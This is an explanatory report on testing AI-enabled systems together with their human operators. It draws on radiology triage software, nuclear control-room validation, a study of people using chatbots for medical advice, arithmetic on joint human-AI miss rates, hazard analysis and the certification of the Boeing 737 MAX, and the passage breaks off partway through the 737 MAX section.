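# Testing AI-enabled systems together with their human operators: integration testing and its limits

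## What is tested when people are part of the system

An AI-enabled system combines software, equipment, procedures and people, and uses an AI model for at least one function, such as reading an image, ranking a list, drafting a message or steering a vehicle. There is usually an operator, a person who reads the model's output, acts on it or stands ready to stop it. Testing the model alone yields component metrics, such as accuracy on a fixed set of cases. An integration test runs several parts together to find faults that no part shows by itself. When the operator is one of those parts, the test has to include people. The aim is to learn about system-level safety, meaning how rarely the whole system, including its people, produces a harmful outcome in its conditions of use.

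### One system and its parts

Radiologists work through a queue of images, and a scan that shows a blood clot in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism) may sit behind routine ones. Many hospitals use AI triage software to analyse scans as they arrive and flag the suspicious ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, the software prioritises time-sensitive images for specified clinicians and provides no other information from its analysis, so the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

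Scans reach the AI through the data feed. At the hospital in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, which used AI to find bleeding in the brain, every relevant scan went to the software automatically. Five radiology societies warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that image labels are often incomplete and study names vary, so routing scans by label alone is unreliable.

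The model is tested next, using component metrics. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) gives Aidoc's product BriefCase a sensitivity of 90.6 per cent (the share of real clots it flags) and a specificity of 89.9 per cent (the share of clot-free scans it leaves unflagged).

The flag then has to reach a person through some display. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* describes a small window on the workstation that lists the flagged scans, offers selected images from each and can sound an alert. Other products reorder the queue itself. The choice of display may greatly affect turnaround time. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the queue cut turnaround time by 43.7 per cent and passive notification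 windows cut it by 7.6 per cent. The figures come from different studies, so other differences between the hospitals may account for some of the gap.

The operator is the radiologist, who works within a procedure that determines who reads what next, who covers the night, and whether an alert justifies interrupting a half-read scan. At the brain-bleed hospital, radiologists used to read scans in the order they arrived, until the software began ordering them by urgency. Radiologists also read many kinds of image that the model doesn't analyse. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, 15 per cent of the lung scans that the software was built to analyse showed a clot, but across the radiologists' whole workload a clot turned up about once in 313 exams.

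The last thing to measure in the chain is the outcome. Thompson and colleagues at the FDA and the University of Chicago measured the time from the end of a scan to the first radiologist's sign-off, before and after one academic hospital installed the software. For patients with a clot, the mean time during working hours fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a reduction of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.85 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that chance could easily produce.

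The model was the same at noon and at midnight. What differed was the queue. If exams arrive on average every *a* minutes, each takes *r* minutes to read and *n* radiologists are reading, then the share of their time that reading takes up is

load = r / (n × a)

During the day, an exam arrived every 2.17 minutes and took about 6.2 minutes to read. With three radiologists, that is a load of about 95 per cent, so scans queue up and moving one to the front saves time. Off-hours, an exam arrived every 3.19 minutes and the load was about 65 per cent, so few scans were waiting and moving one forward saved little. A before-and-after comparison at a single hospital could also reflect other changes, but the team's queueing simulation, using the hospital's own arrival and reading times, predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during the day and 2.1 minutes off-hours, close to what they observed. In the same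 simulation, adding a fourth daytime radiologist nearly eliminated the saving.

The outcome measure depends on how times are recorded. The team dropped 5,327 of the 16,579 scans they had collected because the timestamps put the end of the report before the end of the scan. Staff entered the end of the scan by hand, while software logged the end of the report. Patients also need further care after the report is complete, and the study assumed that triage had no effect on how long those later steps took.

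In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* already requires performance testing to cover both the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy and "triage effectiveness", for instance whether clinicians get to the prioritised images sooner.

### What the operator is there to do

People often describe such systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act on, approve or be able to stop what the AI does. The phrase covers at least three different jobs, and a test that suits one can miss the main risk in another.

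In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and the operator decides, so the test has to examine reliance, which means acting on the AI's output. Reliance is appropriate when the operator accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output, so the test needs cases of both kinds. It also needs similar operators working without the AI for comparison. The typical failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

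Triage software is a borderline case of this role, and small design choices can determine whether it fits. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a study in which software reordered the radiologists' worklist without their knowledge. They could not rely on the AI's opinion because they did not see it. The median time to report on non-urgent scans that the AI flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, the radiologists saw the flags. Flagged outpatient scans waited 70 minutes on average, compared with 674 for unflagged ones, but only 39 outpatient scans were flagged, and the software made no significant difference for emergency patients. A radiologist who has seen the selected images in the alert window has arguably received advice, however the device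 is officially defined. For the hidden version, a tester might reasonably concentrate on waiting times, including those of patients whose clots or bleeds the model missed and whose scans now wait behind the flagged ones. For the visible version, the tester should also check the diagnoses.

Other operators must approve each action before the AI takes it, as when a software agent asks before running a command or a planning tool submits an order for signature. Testers need to find out whether the approver catches bad proposals at the pace and volume of real work. If every proposal in the test is sound, an operator who clicks "approve" without reading gets a perfect score, so testers include known faults, called seeded errors, and count how many the operator catches. They also need to check what the approval screen shows, because an operator can't reject a command based on information the screen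 leaves out.

In the remaining role, the AI acts by itself while the operator supervises and steps in when something goes wrong. Nuclear control rooms worked this way long before machine learning. In their 1990s paper *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel call the reactor operator a supervisory controller, because the plant's performance depends on human and automatic control together. They give several reasons why the job is hard. Operators cannot see the process and must infer its state from indicators. Equipment fails so rarely that they may attribute an alarm to a badly calibrated instrument. Too little work also causes boredom, which harms performance just as too much work does.

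A test of supervision needs long uneventful stretches and a fault that begins without warning. The tester then checks whether the operator noticed the fault, understood it and took over in time. A ten-minute demonstration with an alert volunteer who expects trouble is a much easier test.

Designers sometimes go further and remove the operator. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats removing or greatly reducing human involvement as a separate problem for developmental test and evaluation (DT&E), and calls for iterative evaluation as capabilities grow. One reason is that operators make many small corrections that no specification lists, and when they leave, that work either passes to the software or goes undone.

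An operator's role in practice may also differ from the one in the manual. An approver who receives a proposal every few seconds will probably end up supervising instead, glancing at the stream and stopping it only when something looks odd. Testers who rely on the manual would then be testing a way of working that operators don't follow.

### Levels of testing

Engineers usually test the parts of a system before they test the whole. A unit test checks one part against its specification, for example by running the model on a set of labelled scans or by testing the code that reads an image file. Integration tests join parts and check what passes between them, for example whether a flag from the model appears next to the right patient in the queue. System tests check the complete system against its requirements. In operational testing, the intended users do their real work with the system in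 the setting it was built for.

Each level of testing builds on the one below, for practical reasons. If testers already trust the model and the queue software separately, and a flag appears on the wrong patient, they can start by checking the connection between the two. If they trust neither, they have to search everything. Lower-level tests are also faster, because a computer can run ten thousand scans through a model overnight, while a radiologist can read only a handful in an hour. A failure at a low level is good reason to stop, but a pass only justifies going on to the next level and is little evidence of what will happen there.

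The US Air Force has long tested systems in two stages, developmental and then operational, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force). Developmental testing covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software, and verifies that the product meets its technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the product under realistic conditions. An aircraft must pass developmental testing before it moves on to operational testing. If it fails the first stage, it goes back to the engineers, and if it fails the second, it returns to developmental testing.

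According to the National Academies, this clear division worked well for most weapon systems for some 70 years but fails for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were not in their training data, and the remedy is to collect data on those conditions and retrain. But retraining changes a component at the bottom of the stack, and all the tests of the levels above it were run with the old component. Strictly, their results hold only for the test article, which is the exact version and configuration tested.

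Another reason people fit the scheme badly is that they have no specification. A radiologist is licensed, but no unit test can establish how she will behave once an alert window appears on her screen. Her behaviour with the tool emerges only when she uses it, so the last stage of a long programme, when design changes cost most, is a poor time to start testing it. Newer guidance moves this testing earlier. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust (confidence that matches the system's actual reliability) and emergent behaviour among the areas for developmental testing, and calls for the results to inform both the design and the plan for how forces will use the system.

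### Four focus areas

Test levels describe the order in which testing is done. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) instead divides the testing of AI-enabled systems by subject into four areas and has published a framework for each. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the triage software.

| Focus area | What the framework covers | A question for the triage system |
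|---|---|---|
| AI model | Data, algorithm, bias, resilience, drift (loss of accuracy as conditions change) | What share of clots does the model flag, and on which scanners and patients? |
| Systems integration | Functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility, security | Does every relevant scan reach the model, and every flag a workstation? |
| Human systems integration | User trust, cognitive load, transparency | Do radiologists notice the alert, and how do they read a scan that has none? |
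| Operational | Effectiveness, suitability and survivability in real conditions | Do patients with clots get a report sooner, by day and by night? |

The division helps with planning, since each area calls for different skills and equipment. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical artifact and neglected its integration with operators. The division also helps counter this habit.

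In real testing the areas overlap. For example, a team that tuned the triage model's threshold for flagging scans on model data alone would also settle operational and human-systems questions without noticing. Thompson and colleagues simulated a range of thresholds for the daytime queue. A model that flags nothing saves no time. As the threshold loosens, the time saved rises, levels off and then shrinks as false alarms are placed ahead of real clots, until a model that flags everything again saves none. The best threshold therefore depends on staffing and arrival rates, which belong to the operational area. The threshold also determines how often the model raises a false alert, which is a human-systems matter.

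### Where the practice comes from

Testing machine and crew together is older than any of these tools. In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was reviewing designs for advanced reactors and needed a way to judge whether people could run them safely. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out the method for the commission. Integrated system validation is the nuclear industry's performance test of hardware, software and crew together. Crews work through scenarios, which are scripted situations with a defined start, events and end.

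O'Hara and Wachtel argue that a complex system may fail to achieve its objectives even if every component works in isolation. Engineers had traditionally declared such a system valid once they had shown that its components were reliable and acceptable, which left out the interactions among hardware, software and personnel. Significant incidents typically develop slowly from several small human and machine failures, none of which need look alarming by itself. Goals can also conflict in ways that testing a pump or a display would not reveal. For example, pressure to keep producing power may work against safety, and they cite the 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a case of this.

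A validation test can only approximate real operation, since nobody can stage a real reactor accident to see how the crew copes. The method of O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues therefore deals mostly with when a reviewer can generalize from the test to the working plant, and it requires four kinds of validity. System representation means that the simulated plant, the people and the events resemble the real ones in whatever affects performance; using engineers in place of operators would undermine it. Performance representation means that the measures cover what matters for safety. Test design validity means that the way the trials are run does not itself produce the result, as it might if every crew met the easy scenarios first. Statistical conclusion validity means that the data, often from only a few crews, support the verdict.

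O'Hara and Wachtel claim only a probabilistic prediction, even when a test meets all four conditions. The finished plant may differ from the simulated one, and its operators may be trained differently from those in the test. Validation tests also usually leave out the organisation around the control room, including its safety culture, although running the plant safely depends on it.

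## Why good component scores do not show that the whole is safe

A component score describes what a model does with input that a tester has prepared. In use, an operator often supplies the input and then has to act on the output, and either step can go wrong however good the model is. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured failures at both steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work out a medical problem, most of them with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots.

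### A chain of losses

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They all agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

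The researchers also tested the models alone, by giving them the full text of each scenario 60 times. On average, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. In conversations with users, the models' replies included a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, but users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

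| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Llama 3 scored best when tested without users, and Command R+ scored worst. In conversations with users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions afterwards. Chance could explain some of these differences, but a buyer who ranked the models by their scores without users would have learned little about how well people would do with them.

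Some of the loss occurred because users left out details that the models had been given when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also responded inconsistently. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

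The rest of the loss happened when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Overall, users named a relevant condition at best about half as often as the models mentioned one.

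The models alone, however, chose the correct course of action in only 56.3 per cent of cases. Users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from the control group. A component test would have been enough to raise doubts about how well the models choose a course of action, but it would have raised none about how well they name conditions.

Bean and colleagues also took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modelled on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, so it leaves out both steps where users had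 trouble. Conversations with simulated users also predicted real users' results poorly.

The loss may be larger or smaller with other models or users. The scenarios described common conditions, and no participant was ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether people using them will do better. People with more medical knowledge may get more from the same kind of tool. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which 68 students worked through cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for the others. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of LLM users had the right answer and none of the other students did. A medical student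 probably knows which findings to type in and can recognise a good suggestion, and testing the model alone would not show how much that knowledge affects the result.

### How two good parts can make a worse whole

In a hypothetical screening system, an AI misses 5 per cent of dangerous cases and an operator working alone misses 20 per cent. If the operator's misses are independent of the AI's, and the operator heeds every correct alert, together they miss 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, of dangerous cases. Designers often have this calculation in mind when they add a human check.

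Both assumptions can fail. An operator who has come to trust the AI may look less carefully at cases it leaves unflagged, and some cases are hard for people and software alike. The operator may also dismiss alerts that are correct. Let *a* be the share of dangerous cases that the AI misses, *m* the share of those that the operator misses too, and *d* the share of correct alerts that the operator dismisses. Then

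joint miss rate = a × m + (1 − a) × d

With *m* at 70 per cent and *d* at 10 per cent, the joint miss rate is 3.5 + 9.5 = 13 per cent. That is lower than the operator's miss rate alone, but more than twice the AI's. The table gives the result for 1,000 dangerous cases, and then the results of changing one number at a time.

| Assumptions | Missed by both | Correct alerts dismissed | Total missed |
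|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses 5%; independent misses; operator heeds every alert | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| AI misses 5%; operator misses 70% of those and dismisses 10% of correct alerts | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| As above, but the AI misses only 2% | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| As above, but the AI misses nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AI misses 5%; operator misses 70% of those and dismisses 5% of correct alerts | 35 | about 48 | about 83 |

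Even with a perfect model, 100 dangerous cases would go unhandled, because the operator would still dismiss a tenth of the alerts. Halving the dismissals would prevent more unhandled cases than any improvement to the model could. A team that tracked only the model's miss rate would keep working on the smaller problem.

It follows from the formula that the pair beats the AI alone only when *d* is smaller than a(1 − m)/(1 − a). In the example, the operator can dismiss at most 1.6 per cent of correct alerts. Even an operator who catches 80 per cent of the AI's misses can dismiss only 4.2 per cent. These limits are low because the AI gets 950 cases right and 50 wrong, so there are far more correct alerts to dismiss than misses to catch. A human check therefore has more difficulty improving on the AI as the model gets better.

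Operators have reasons to dismiss alerts. The figures for the triage software that Thompson and colleagues studied imply that about four alerts in ten were false. A radiologist who has seen that many false alerts has good reason to doubt any single alert, including a correct one. When the danger is rarer, a larger share of alerts are false, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

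### Experiments on people, AI and both together

Experiments can show whether real pairs look more like the top row of the table or the rows below it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

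People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was in decision tasks, where people choose among a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but that gain, taken by itself, could have been chance. Most safety-relevant work with AI, such as accepting an alert or approving a command, is a decision task.

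The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

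| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If errors had been independent and participants had always known whom to believe, the pair would have reached about 95 per cent on birds and 88 per cent on reviews. Actual accuracy was close to this on birds but far below it on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That would explain why one system succeeded and the other failed, even though the component score was 73 per cent in both.

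The overall loss is less settled than a single average suggests, because the effects varied enormously between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, so there was little evidence about other ways of working together. Participants also often had no chance to learn. A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, links explanations from the AI to a gain over the better of the person or the AI alone when participants also found out whether their answers were right, and to a loss when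 they did not. The studies being compared differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a short experiment without feedback may underrate operators who see how their cases turn out, though many operators never do.

Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of LLMs. In October 2026 the same team released a successor covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better where people and AI divided the work.

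The comparison with the AI alone deserves some caution. It rests on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI by itself, and the estimated effect shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step. They accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, so their data probably include few of the newest models. Still, the two analyses agree on the direction of both effects, even though they share almost no studies.

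People and LLMs sometimes perform better together than either does alone. Woelfle and colleagues (2024) had people and AI assess the quality of systematic reviews in medicine. Together they reached accuracies of 89 to 96 per cent, higher than either alone.

Even a favourable average can mislead in a safety case. These meta-analyses put speed, accuracy and quality on a single scale, and most of the tasks involve no rare catastrophe. A human-AI combination could raise average accuracy and still miss more of the few cases that matter most.

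### The case for an imperfect second check

Some critics of component testing argue instead that it makes AI look more dangerous than it is. Zhou and colleagues considered current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at identifying laboratory hazards in a test called LabSafety Bench. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) replies that safety engineers judge a protective layer by what it catches after other layers have failed. If a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI misses 30 per cent, together they miss 6 per cent. A tired researcher on a night shift who misses half would miss only 15 per cent with the AI's help.

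These figures are calculations that rest on the same two assumptions as the 1 per cent figure above. Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on people acting on the alerts, and describes correlated errors, as when people defer uncritically to the AI, as the most dangerous situation. The pair can still miss fewer hazards than the researcher alone when the assumptions weaken. If the researcher heeds 90 per cent of the AI's alerts about hazards he or she would otherwise miss, the pair misses 7.4 per cent. If the researcher also relaxes and starts missing 40 per cent unaided, the figure rises to 14.8 per cent, still below the original 20. The AI would make matters worse only if the researcher's own miss rate passed 54 per cent. If instead the researcher stays alert but the AI catches only 35 per cent of the hazards that people miss, because both struggle with the same ones, the pair misses 13.7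 per cent.

The argument is fairly robust if the AI only adds warnings and people never dismiss a hazard they have found themselves just because the software raised no alarm. Automation bias makes the second condition hard to guarantee, since operators can easily start to assume that no alarm means no hazard. The calculation also depends on people heeding alerts. Those who face many false alarms tend to stop doing so, but Radpour treats false alarms as mere friction.

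Both meta-analyses support the argument when the pair is compared with a person alone. The argument also fits a clinical study that Radpour cites, in which diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 per cent once doctors had AI support. The pessimistic finding comes from comparing the pair with the AI alone. A hospital that will keep its radiologists anyway can therefore gain from a mediocre AI, but a company that relies on human approval to make a strong AI safer needs evidence that its approvers correct more errors than they introduce.

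People using an AI system can even do worse than people working without one. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, participants who used a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, probably because the chatbot replaced the searching they would otherwise have done instead of adding a check to it.

### Arguments over testing people and AI together

Radpour and the critics of high benchmark scores agree that people and AI have to be measured together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should make such measurement central to evaluation. Their main reason is that benchmarks steer development, so tests of AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for people. They add that evaluators who ask whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are already judging a person and an AI together, and that testing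 the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that raising a model's accuracy can lower the team's performance, because people find it harder to predict when a more complex model will fail.

The usual objection to testing with human participants is that it is slow and expensive. Testers have to obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and wait for them to finish, while a benchmark can run overnight. In response, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would use standalone benchmarks for basic screening, stand-ins for human users while they refine a design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. Kulveit and colleagues also propose shared test platforms to spread the expense.

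The researchers in the Oxford experiment paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. That total excludes the doctors' time, the platform and the analysis, and a study with radiologists or reactor operators would cost far more per person. Publishing the results took longer. A preprint came out about six months after data collection ended, and the peer-reviewed article after 16 months. Even six months is a long wait for anyone deciding whether to deploy a newer model.

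Another objection is that AI researchers need only borrow existing methods from the field of human-computer interaction. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this field has sound measures of trust and mental workload, but most of these measures need surveys or trained observers, which don't scale to hundreds of submissions on a public leaderboard. This matters less to a hospital or an air force testing one system before using it.

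Component tests are still necessary because testers can't tell from a high joint miss rate which part failed. Bean and colleagues could find where performance was lost only because they had also tested the models alone and kept the conversations.

### How much evaluation stops at the component

Most evaluators still measure the parts. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness, privacy and trust from 257 computing papers. Of these, 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output and 25.4 per cent the interaction between users and output (some measures count under several headings). Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, put the share that assesses the full system at 3 per cent. Most of those full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy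 consumption, and do not measure whether an operator catches an error.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a component measurement to harm that users later experienced. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Their collection covers ethics measures published up to 2023, so it provides little evidence about operational tests in medicine or defence, where trials with users are more common.

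Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with one another and with their surroundings. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. That ratio exaggerates the scarcity of such audits, because the starting number included 1,443 duplicates and many papers on unrelated subjects, and the reviewers left out evaluations that never mention auditing. A better sign of the scarcity is that in 65.5 per cent of the 58, the writers propose or outline an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues ran their database search in November 2024, so these figures may be out of date.

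They contrast this with aviation, where integration audits date from the 1960s and are mandatory for all aircraft. Auditors must be independent, follow a traceable process and gather evidence at the level of the fault, so a claim about the whole system requires a test of the whole system. Even these rules don't guarantee safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The manufacturer had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots had received no training in countering its errors.

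Audits of AI integration often rely on component scores. Auditors assess technical performance more often than any other quality, in 69.0 per cent of the 58 documents, and they usually measure it on the model. In one audit of systems that classify skin cancer, for example, the auditors reported model-level figures such as sensitivity as if they described the whole system. Only four of the 58 documents (6.9 per cent) assess oversight, meaning whether the people in charge have clear authority over decisions and use it.

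## Stating what the test must show

To assess oversight, testers must first decide what the operator should notice, what the operator should do about it, and how quickly. "A radiologist reviews every scan" describes a procedure but doesn't specify anything a tester can measure. Hazard analysis turns such descriptions into claims that a test can refute. Testers do most of this work at a desk before they use a simulator.

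### From a harmful outcome to its causes

The analysis begins with the system boundary. Testers have to include or simulate everything inside it and take everything outside it as given. For the triage software described earlier, a workable boundary runs from the end of the scan to the signed report and contains the data feed, the model, the worklist, the radiologists and the rules on who reads what next. A boundary around the program alone would leave out the radiologists and the night rota. A boundary around the whole hospital would include treatment on the wards, which no test of a reading room can reproduce.

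Testers then list the harmful outcomes and the conditions that lead to them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls a condition that can lead to harm a hazard, and defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. In the triage example, the harm is death or disability after late treatment, and the hazard is a clot that goes unreported for longer than the patient can safely wait. Testers can measure the hazard inside the boundary, but the harm also depends on what happens on the ward.

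Next they ask how the hazard could arise. Engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis, which works upwards from each way a part can fail, and fault trees, which work downwards from a harmful condition to the failures behind it. They use both mainly to find parts that can fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part meets its specification.

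An STPA analyst names the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each process and what information comes back. In the triage system, the radiologist controls which scan to open and when to finish with it, and the worklist and alerts provide the feedback. The analyst then asks in what circumstances each control action would lead to a hazard. STPA has four prompts for this, which the table applies to opening and reading a scan.

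| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | Nobody opens a flagged scan because each radiologist thinks a colleague has it |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | The radiologist turns to a false alert just before reaching a scan with a real clot |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The radiologist leaves a scan until last because it has no flag |
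| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The radiologist closes a scan after checking only the images shown in the alert window |

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a scan showing a clot can be left until last even when the model, the worklist and the radiologist all do what they should. The model meets its specification while leaving about nine clots in a hundred unflagged, the worklist shows no flag for those scans, and the radiologist opens flagged scans first.

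The figures from Thompson and colleagues' hospital imply that only about one exam in 200 carries a flag, so the flagged scans that overtake a missed one would barely delay it. A much longer delay could occur if radiologists gradually came to treat an unflagged lung scan as probably normal and saved it for a quiet moment, even though no part had failed and nobody had broken a rule. The designers were therefore assuming, perhaps without ever writing it down, that radiologists would give unflagged lung scans the same priority as before.

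STPA produces a list of things to test. It doesn't estimate how often any of this happens, and analysts can miss a route that their diagram leaves out.

### Writing down what the operator is assumed to do

Each assumption about the operator needs a matching claim that names the people, the conditions, the measure and the limit. The limits in this table are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Claim that a test could refute |
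|---|---|
| The radiologist notices an alert while reading another scan | With a normal daytime queue, radiologists open at least 95 per cent of flagged scans within 10 minutes |
| Unflagged lung scans keep their old priority | Unflagged scans with clots wait at most 5 minutes longer, on average, than the same scans in sessions without the software |
| Radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before | On clots that the model misses, their miss rate is at most 2 percentage points above that of similar radiologists working without it |
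| Someone notices if the software stops working | Within 30 minutes of a break in the data feed, a person on shift reports it |

The last assumption is easy to overlook because the operator has to notice that something is missing. An empty alert window looks the same when there are no clots as when there is no data.

A claim can also be too easy to meet, for instance if radiologists in the test know that every session contains a broken feed. The claim should therefore specify what the operators know beforehand and what else they must attend to.

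### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found this kind of gap when it examined how Boeing had certified the 737 MAX. The gap involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional automation with fixed rules and no AI. Boeing added MCAS because the new aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when the angle-of-attack reading from either of two sensors passed a threshold. It then moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

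Boeing had to classify how serious it would be if MCAS acted when it should not. It chose "major", a class for improbable events that reduce control or redundancy or increase the crew's workload, and less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet. Boeing's choice depended on what pilots would do. It assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with ordinary control inputs, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the forces on the controls and follow memorised procedures. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions.

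Boeing tested pilots in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, so the trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to examine the response to this movement whatever the cause. The simulation therefore left out the faulty sensor reading that could set off MCAS, and that reading's other effects. In the aircraft, a false high reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

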